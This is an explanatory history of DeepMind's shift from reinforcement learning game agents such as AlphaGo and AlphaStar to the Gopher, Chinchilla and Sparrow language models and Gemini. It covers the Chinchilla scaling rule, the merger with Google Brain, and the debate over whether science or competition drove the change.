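# DeepMind's shift from reinforcement learning agents to Gemini language models

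## DeepMind's work before ChatGPT: game-playing agents, Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 as an AI research laboratory, and Google bought it in 2014. It became known for agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions in an environment, usually a game. From 2020 its researchers also built language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. Some of these were the strongest of their day, but DeepMind did not turn any of them into a public chatbot. Its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within five months Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, a family of models built around a language model.

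The main dates are these:

- 2016: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beats the champion Lee Sedol.
- 2021: DeepMind publishes Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).
- 2022: DeepMind publishes Chinchilla, a smaller and better language model, and Sparrow, a dialogue system that it does not release.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
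- April 2023: Google announces the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain.
- December 2023: Google DeepMind launches Gemini.
- August 2026: Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and its leader until then, gives up day-to-day leadership.

### Reinforcement learning and AlphaGo

Google DeepMind, in the history on its website, puts the lab's early success down to deep reinforcement learning, with games as the testing ground. Reinforcement learning is training by consequences. An agent starts in some state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and sometimes collects a reward, a number that the designers have chosen to stand for success. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, often a set of probabilities over the available moves. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which tend to lead to reward become more likely. ("Deep" means only that a neural network with many layers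 does the choosing.) *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all random outcomes, including the agent's own random choices. The formula adds up rewards over the whole episode, so a move that earns no reward now can still be the right one.

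DeepMind's first famous agent, the Deep Q-Network, learned to play 49 Atari games from only the screen pixels and the score, as Moufarek and Bolton recount in *From Atari to EVE Online* (2026). Go is harder to learn this way because the reward is zero until the last move, when it becomes +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Searching every possible sequence of moves is also infeasible. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts a game at about 150 moves with about 250 legal choices at each, so the number of possible sequences is about 360 digits long.

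AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to reduce the search. A policy network gives a probability for each legal move in a position, so the program can examine only the promising ones. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program does not have to play every line to its end.

The training began with people. The team took 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained a policy network to predict the move that the human expert had made. It got 57.0% of them right, where the best result from any other group was 44.4%. Then came self-play. A copy of this network played games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure changed the network's parameters $\rho$ according to

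$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the final result, +1 or −1, for the player who moved at time $t$. In plain terms, every move by the winner became a little more likely and every move by the loser a little less. The self-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated humans. Without looking a single move ahead, it also beat Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, in 85% of games. The best earlier network of this sort, which had learned only from human moves, had managed 11%.

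To train the value network, the team generated another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. They used only one position per game because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result. When they trained on whole games, the network memorised who had won.

When AlphaGo plays, it combines these parts in a tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest sum of its average evaluation so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it, which encourages the search to explore less-visited moves. At the end of the branch, the program mixes the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and passes this evaluation back up the tree. When time runs out, it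 plays the move it has visited most often.

In AlphaGo's search, the network that imitated humans was better at suggesting moves than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans consider a varied set of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best. DeepMind's most celebrated reinforcement learning system was therefore a hybrid, which used prediction of human behaviour to propose moves and reinforcement learning to judge them. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, before beating Lee Sedol.

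### What AlphaZero removed and AlphaStar added

DeepMind first removed human games from AlphaGo's training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a version that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It used one network instead of two, made no quick playouts, and took only the stones on the board as input. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

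Two months later, AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go. Its predecessors had exploited the fact that a Go position means the same thing when the board is rotated or reflected. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forward, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped relying on it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They also accounted for draws and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They trained the network to predict how each game ended and to match the move probabilities that the tree search reached with more computation. Search thus improved the network, which made later searches better.

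AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of 100 games to it. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Those four hours involved a lot of computation, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel. The word "general" in the paper's title applies to the training method, which carried over from one game to another. The team trained a separate network for each game, and a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

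Board games also show players the whole position, whereas in StarCraft II, a real-time war game, players see only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and thousands of steps per game. Their agent, AlphaStar, needed two things that AlphaZero did not.

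AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, because random exploration will almost never find the long run of correct steps needed to build an air force in StarCraft II and use it well. Later training also penalised it for straying too far from what it had learned from those games. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used all of it. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players.

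AlphaStar also trained in a league. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that plays only against itself may keep repeating the same strategies without improving. The league gave AlphaStar a changing population of almost 900 opponents, some of which were there only to find its weaknesses. After 44 days, it ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked human players. Those players did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so the ranking does not show how well it would have done against people who could study it and try again.

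DeepMind announced an earlier version of the agent in *AlphaStar* (2019). Its network included a transformer, the design that Google Brain had invented in 2017 and that underlies almost all large language models. The team wrote in the announcement that it expected the architecture to help with other tasks involving long sequences, including language modelling.

### Language models, and how their training differs

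A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$P(X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula as the basis of Gopher. It is a basic rule of probability that applies to any sequence, but it reduces modelling all of written language to one small task repeated billions of times, predicting the next token from the text so far. To write text, the model picks a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again.

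When a Go-playing agent places a stone in a corner at move 60, it gets no immediate signal of whether the move was good. If it wins ninety moves later, the update strengthens all of its moves in that game, including the blunders. Only over a great many games are good moves strengthened more than bad ones. The feedback is sparse and delayed, but it measures the actual goal, winning, and can favour a move that no human has ever played.

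When a language model trains on the sentence "The kettle is boiling, so take it off the stove", it receives everything up to "off the" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives the next word, "stove", a probability of 0.5, its penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. If it gives 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6, and the training procedure makes a larger correction. Every token produces a correction immediately, and nobody has to build a game or define a reward. But the target is whatever somebody wrote, so the model learns from false sentences as readily as from true ones, and its predictions don't affect the text it receives.

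The AlphaGo paper describes learning from human moves as fast and efficient, and self-play as the step that directs the network towards winning rather than predicting accurately. Rae and colleagues likewise concede that predicting text only approximates any particular goal. Game-playing agents and language models also had a training method in common, since AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by learning to predict moves, much as a language model learns to predict words.

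### Gopher

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books, news and computer code. Rae and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks. Earlier language models, including OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, had published results on 124 of these, and Gopher did better on 100 of them. On a reading test for high-school pupils, Gopher scored 71.6%, while the previous best score by a language model was 47.9%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

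Comparisons with other labs' models could not separate the effect of Gopher's size from that of its better training text, so the team also trained five smaller models, with up to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of tokens. Gopher beat the best of these by more than 25% on about half of the tasks. The gains were largest in subjects such as medicine, science and the humanities, and much smaller in logic and mathematics. On the MMLU questions in abstract algebra, Gopher scored 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and it did slightly worse in high-school mathematics. The team concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Language models have since far exceeded these scores, so the conclusion holds, if at all, only for scale without other improvements.

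DeepMind published the Gopher paper in December 2021, but the attached model card, a standard description of the model, dates Gopher to December 2020. That was the year OpenAI presented GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT. The card lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and rules out a public release. For about a year, then, DeepMind had a language model that beat published competitors on most tests but had not published a paper on it.

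Some of the researchers who built DeepMind's game-playing agents also worked on its language models. Laurent Sifre and George van den Driessche co-wrote both the AlphaGo and Gopher papers. Oriol Vinyals, the first author on AlphaStar, worked on Gopher and Chinchilla. DeepMind published both language models' papers before ChatGPT was released, so it did not begin this work in response to ChatGPT.

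### Chinchilla and its scaling rule

With Gopher, DeepMind followed the trend of the time, which was to make models bigger while training them all on roughly 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether this was a sensible use of computing power. With a fixed amount of training compute, meaning a fixed total of arithmetic operations, a lab can train a large model on less text or a small model on more text. The researchers wanted to know which would predict text better.

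To find out, they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They analysed the runs in three ways. In one they followed the training curves of models of fixed sizes and noted which size had the lowest loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) at each level of compute. In another they fixed the compute at nine levels, varied the size, and looked for the bottom of each resulting valley. In the last they fitted a formula to all the results:

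$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The term $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training. The formula shows the flaw in the common practice of raising $N$ while leaving $D$ alone, which shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged.

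All three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a lab should make its model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier recommended 5.5 times the size and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to the schedule for reducing the size of adjustments during training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they could have been.

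The prediction for Gopher was blunt. With the same compute, a model a quarter of the size should do better. So they built one. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For Gopher, this approximation gives 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives about 5.9 × 10²³. The results differ because the approximation is rough. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher using a fuller count, and they treat the two budgets as equal.

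| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute by the 6ND approximation | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on MMLU and did better in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1%, up from Gopher's 54.4%.

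Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable training runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. They also warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test material. They therefore put more weight on benchmarks like MMLU than on text prediction. Still, they predicted before training Chinchilla that it would outperform Gopher, and a successful prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted to existing results.

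Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, list the complaints about the Chinchilla rule: wide margins of error, some disagreement among the three methods, and the conflict with Kaplan's results. Other researchers had already traced part of that conflict to whether a study counts a model's embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published parameter counts differ from those implied by the models' published designs, by as much as 15.2%. When they repeated the fit with each plausible set of counts, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately introduced errors into the counts. Some errors, such as adding the same constant to every model's count, could make the best ratio drift as compute grows, but only if they were sizable. These results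 are reassuring about the arithmetic but less informative about models far larger than those in the original experiments, because the study refits the old runs and adds no new ones.

Many newer models nonetheless train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Their makers may still accept the rule, which finds the best model for a given amount of training computation but leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A finished model only makes predictions, so running it takes about two. Once Chinchilla had processed 4.2 trillion tokens for its users, three times its training text, running it would have taken as much computation as training it. A company with a popular chatbot can reach that point quickly. It can then save money by choosing a smaller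 model than the rule recommends and training it for longer, since the extra training is a single expense and the saving recurs with every answer. Hoffmann and colleagues had already listed lower running costs among Chinchilla's advantages, though DeepMind had no chatbot that could benefit from them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the Chinchilla paper. People have argued since about why DeepMind then changed course, and in particular whether its leaders were responding to scientific results or to competition. They also disagree about what became of the caution that had kept the lab from releasing Gopher and Sparrow to the public, and about whether DeepMind abandoned reinforcement learning when it built Gemini or made it part of the new models. David Silver of the AlphaGo team had argued that reinforcement learning could be enough to produce intelligence.

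## Why DeepMind turned to Gemini: its leaders' account and its critics'

### What Hassabis says he misjudged

When Hassabis founded DeepMind, he thought language was the wrong place to look for intelligence. His business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". In his view, words are only symbols, and a machine that learns how symbols go together still does not know what they stand for. To learn that, it has to act in a world, either through a robot body or in a simulation such as a game. DeepMind therefore valued games as a kind of experience for its agents as well as a convenient test.

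Hassabis has since changed his mind. In the years after ChatGPT came out, he talked at length with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, appeared in 2026. He told Mallaby that he had misjudged two things.

One issue was grounding, the link between words and the things they refer to. An AI program of the 1990s might store the statement that a dog has legs but be unable to connect the word "legs" with anything in a picture of a dog. Hassabis used to think that a system that had read all of Wikipedia would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes or what a weight feels like in the hand. He now thinks that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". His explanation is that the people companies hire to judge chatbots' answers have lived in the physical world, and a model trained on their judgements picks up some of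 what they know.

His conclusion is more convincing than this argument for it. Gopher learned only to predict text, without human judges rating its answers, and it still did far better than smaller models in subjects such as medicine and science. Whatever it knew about the physical world must have come from the text, which was written by people with direct experience of that world.

Hassabis also misjudged the variety of human behaviour. Five or ten years earlier, he would have called it practically infinite, perhaps $10^{50}$ bits of information, and would have expected training on internet text to produce "pathetic" results. He now puts the figure at around $10^{13}$. The internet holds roughly 14 trillion words, and models trained on a few trillion tokens seem to capture most of what people do and say.

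These numbers are very rough, since Hassabis is comparing bits with words and the size of the internet is not a count of human experiences. But the two figures differ by a factor of $10^{37}$, so only an enormous error would matter. Someone who believes the higher figure has little reason to build a larger language model, because even a million times more text would be far too little. If the lower figure is right, the job is big but finite, and a company with enough chips can do it. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were already about a tenth of Hassabis's figure for the whole internet.

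Hassabis gives a good explanation of why a rich and talented laboratory put games first. He admits a specific error, and that error would have had the effect he describes. But he gave the explanation after the result of the experiment was known, and it does not establish when he changed his mind, which is largely what he and his critics disagree about.

### The merger with Google Brain

Hassabis also gives a practical reason for merging DeepMind with Google Brain. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that even Google did not have enough compute for two "frontier projects", meaning two attempts to build the world's most capable models, and that it was "getting complicated having two groups".

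If a company divides its chips equally between two teams, the Chinchilla rule implies that each should train a model about 30% smaller, on about 30% less text, than a single team with all the chips would. That would not severely limit either team, but a rival that gave the same total compute to one team would have an advantage over both.

The compute argument explains why Google would not want two teams building large language models, but not why DeepMind should build one at all when it could have gone on building agents. Hassabis can explain that only by his change of mind about language or by outside pressure.

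DeepMind had also spent years seeking more independence from Google. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making the lab independent again. Their lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google did not let the lab leave.

On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind and Google Brain would become "a single, focused unit". In a memo to staff that day, Hassabis wrote that the unit would combine the two groups' talent with Google's computing power and turn out products as well as research (Google DeepMind, 2023). He expected it to work faster, collaborate more closely and make decisions more simply, and he promised to do all this "in a bold and responsible way".

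Hassabis would lead the unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu would head a new scientific board to oversee its research, Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership under him, and Eli Collins would run product. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai and the Google executives Jeff Dean and James Manyika had been working to coordinate their efforts "over recent months". The merger was therefore not a sudden decision, although that work could have begun before ChatGPT's release or just after it.

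Hassabis did not mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or language models in the memo. He has since been franker, telling Fortune that 2023 had been a wake-up call and that Google had needed to recover the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier. *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (The Next Web, 2026) covers an April 2026 podcast interview in which he called the competition "ferocious" and said the lab had needed to become scrappier and to "ship things really quickly".

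### The critics' account

Critics say that DeepMind underrated scaling around 2019, when OpenAI was already making its language models larger, and fell behind as a result. They say this happened because DeepMind looked down on the people who were good at scaling. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". OpenAI revered engineers, whereas DeepMind had the habits of a university department, where building a bigger version of a known system earns little respect.

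In this version, a threat to Google's business changed DeepMind's course. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) recalls that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search engine. In *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, Knowles (2026) says that Pichai then demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model. Knowles thinks Hassabis accepted this without much enthusiasm, since he would rather use AI against disease and climate change than to tidy up people's emails.

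Hassabis himself supplied some of the best evidence for this version. About five months after ChatGPT's release, around the time of the merger, he told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, had "parked the tanks on the lawn". He is unlikely to have described it that way if new evidence about grounding had been his only reason for changing course.

Another common criticism of Hassabis, Mallaby told Axios, is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. This fits less well with the picture of an aloof scientist whom Google pushed into the market. If the criticism is right, he needed little pushing once there was a race to win. Mallaby was himself surprised at how effectively Google and Hassabis "counterpunched", a word that implies they were responding to a rival.

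### How the two accounts hold up

Gopher and Chinchilla don't fit the critics' account well. DeepMind had Gopher two years before ChatGPT, and with Chinchilla it corrected OpenAI's rule for scaling. The lab had also been willing to use brute force elsewhere, as it had used thousands of Google's chips on AlphaZero. Knowles's summary therefore needs an amendment. Pichai could not have made DeepMind start building language models, because it had been doing so for years, but he could make them the lab's main job and turn them into a product.

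Critics can still argue that DeepMind was slow in 2019, even though it finished a model in December 2020. GPT-3 had come out earlier that year, so DeepMind may well have started late and then caught up quickly. Good papers also don't show what a lab's leaders believe, because a lab with hundreds of researchers can have an excellent language team while its chief regards language as a sideline.

The papers are also awkward for Hassabis. If his doubts were scientific, DeepMind already had the results that should have removed them months before ChatGPT. Gopher's weakness at mathematics left some grounds for doubt, but Gopher and Chinchilla had already shown how much a system can learn from text. ChatGPT mostly added evidence that a great many people wanted to use such a system, even with its mistakes. The merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

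Each side has probably explained a different part of the shift. Hassabis's misjudgements explain why DeepMind did not commit fully to language models before 2022, and competition explains why it did in 2023. The two causes are hard to separate because ChatGPT's success was both good evidence that language models were useful and a danger to Google. Another possibility is that DeepMind's leaders believed in the models by 2022 but wanted to keep them in the laboratory for longer.

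Internal records could settle a good deal of this. The most useful would be the share of DeepMind's compute that went to language models in each year from 2019 to 2023:

- If Hassabis changed his mind because of the science, the share should climb after Gopher and Chinchilla, before November 2022.
- If Google's fear of ChatGPT drove the change, the share should stay fairly flat and then jump in the winter of 2022–23.
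- If caution about release was the real brake, language models should already have had a large share by 2022, with little to show for it in products.

Staff numbers by project would be a useful check, because a team can be short of chips for reasons unrelated to its leaders' opinions. Board papers and dated messages between Pichai, Hassabis, Dean and Manyika would show when they first discussed combining the two labs. Without such records, the argument rests mainly on the memories of people with reputations at stake.

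### Gemini's record against its rivals

The merger was supposed to make Google's AI better and faster, and the answer to whether it did has varied a lot from month to month. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it claimed that the largest version beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Google made this comparison itself, and the results did not end OpenAI's lead with the public.

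The high point came with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Nolan writes that it outperformed every rival and led OpenAI to declare its own code red. By the end of that year, Gemini had about 750 million monthly users, according to The Next Web, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen about 65%, according to Lichtenberg. These results justified the triumphant tone of Hassabis's interviews in early 2026.

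Then the lab fell behind again. In May 2026 Pichai promised a major new model for June. People widely expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out, as Mills (2026) notes in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, judged that by August Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

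Three engineers at Google DeepMind told Nolan that the delays came from neglecting AI's ability to write code. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals moved on to coding and agents. Google agreed that it needed to improve in both areas. The engineers spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but test results at the time support what they said about coding.

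On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was becoming chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, without the title of chief executive, and that he answers to Pichai. Dean left the same day to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Oriol Vinyals of the AlphaStar team went with him. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%.

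Three years after the merger put a Londoner in charge of Google's main AI laboratory, the man running it worked at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Some staff told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence. Google denied that power was moving to California, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

That month the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, as DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026) recalls. Less than two months later, on 30 September, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range. Artificial Analysis'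 *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three labs. It also found that Argon was much more likely than Astra to abstain when it lacked an answer, though it got fewer answers right.

Mills cites a report that some Google employees found Argon disappointing in internal tests, though Google called the report inaccurate. Mills also points out that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks. This is a fair concern about any single score, but the next models did well too. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

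The lab's position soon changed. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on 18 November, ranked Neon third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Coding had been the lab's main weakness in August, but on Artificial Analysis' separate test of coding agents, Neon scored 59 to Fable's 58 and cost less than half as much per task. Although the lab had repeatedly missed deadlines over the summer, Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

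It is hard to credit the merger with the successes without also blaming it for the slump, since the same laboratory produced both, and no one can say how two separate labs would have done. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. This makes one rival explanation less likely, that Argon improved because AI had begun to speed up the lab's own work. The finding fits Hassabis's promise, in his April 2023 memo, that pooled talent and computing power would bring faster progress, but it doesn't show that the pooling produced the gain.

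Kavukcuoglu has since shifted the emphasis. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, since the October finding accompanied Argon and Google has released three more models since. A company also has reason to play down such help in a safety report and emphasise it in an interview. If Kavukcuoglu is right about the later models, AI's help accounts for much of their rapid release, alongside any pooling of chips and staff, so that speed is weaker evidence that the merger worked.

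## Sparrow and caution about release, before and after the merger

On 22 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that could answer questions and search Google. DeepMind published Sparrow's methods and failure rates but never opened it to the public. Sparrow is a good case for judging whether the lab held back out of caution, because DeepMind had a working chatbot to release.

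### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a language model that only predicted text and so might follow a question with more questions. The Sparrow team started every conversation with a fixed passage that introduced a helpful, polite assistant and showed how it talked. Chinchilla then predicted what such an assistant would write next.

This prompted model could already chat, and the team turned to reinforcement learning to make it chat well. Unlike AlphaGo's developers, who could rely on each game ending in a win or a loss, the team had no final score for a conversation. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher on the team, told VentureBeat that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has "a rigorous notion of what the answer is", whereas for dialogue "there will be no full definition of success".

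The team therefore took its reward from human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid participants saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most. From these choices the team trained a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r$. The usual formula for fitting such scores is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

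If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If answer A scores two points higher, it predicts that 88% will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The team had also written 23 rules for Sparrow, including bans on threats, hateful or insulting comments and pretending to be a person. It asked participants to talk Sparrow into breaking a rule, and then to say whether Sparrow had broken it. The team used these conversations to train a separate reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates whether Sparrow broke that rule.

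Asking participants separate questions about rules made up for a weakness in simple preferences. Suppose a user asks about a medicine. One answer is friendly and detailed but recommends a dangerous dose, while the other is dull and tells the user to see a doctor. A participant may well prefer the friendly answer, and that preference doesn't record the dangerous advice. A participant asked about the rule on harmful advice is more likely to notice it, and their judgment can then be used in training to identify exactly what was wrong.

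In the last stage, Sparrow generated replies and both reward models scored them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring replies more likely, much as it had made the winner's moves more likely in AlphaGo's training.

Sparrow could also search Google and show the user a passage from the results as evidence for its answer. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) explains that participants compared answers with and without such passages, so the preference model also learned when an answer needed a source.

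### How well it worked

When participants asked factual questions, Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind thought correctness was difficult to verify even for experts, so it asked participants only whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. The 78% is therefore not an accuracy rate, because a false answer supported by a false web page could count towards it.

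Participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, while the original dialogue model had broken the rules roughly three times as often. That was a large improvement for a research project, but the remaining failures would still have been a problem for a public chatbot. If a million people used Sparrow each day and one in a hundred tried once to trick it, it would break a rule 800 times a day.

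The team also found that the training could worsen distributional bias, a slant that participants could not detect using the rules because it shows up only across many answers. If nearly all the nurses in a chatbot's stories are women and nearly all the surgeons are men, the chatbot is biased, but a participant who judges one conversation at a time will not see it, because there is nothing wrong with a single story about a female nurse.

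### Why Sparrow stayed private

DeepMind said in 2022 that Sparrow was not ready. Irving told VentureBeat that the lab had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". The team considered Sparrow's 23 rules preliminary and thought they would need substantial expansion before any real use. It wanted advice from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists and the people a chatbot might affect. Irving said that DeepMind's researchers obviously could not decide the rules alone.

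These were sensible reasons, and the published results support them. But DeepMind also called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept". The team had built it to study how to make chatbots safer, and when VentureBeat asked about commercial uses, Irving said they were "not close to there". DeepMind also had no consumer business of its own to turn a prototype into a product. Since nobody was planning to sell Sparrow, the decision in September 2022 not to release it is only weak evidence of unusual caution.

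ChatGPT made it harder to decide whether to release Sparrow. In an interview six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis sounded more alarmed about AI and also more willing to release it. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said in TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), referring to an old Facebook motto. He compared some competitors to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. He also said DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial with a limited group of users, sometime in 2023.

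TIME attributed the delay to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and Hassabis said it was "right to be cautious on that front". Sparrow had cited sources since September, so the remaining work was presumably to make it do so more reliably. In early March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that a wider release was still expected that year. Hassabis told Axios that developers should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them.

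DeepMind never announced the beta. If it ran a small trial, neither the lab nor the testers have made it public. Seven weeks after the Axios article, Google announced the merger, and the new unit's chatbot work went into Gemini. Google had by then released its own chatbot, Bard, but the parent company made that decision separately, and Bard ran on a language model from Google's own researchers.

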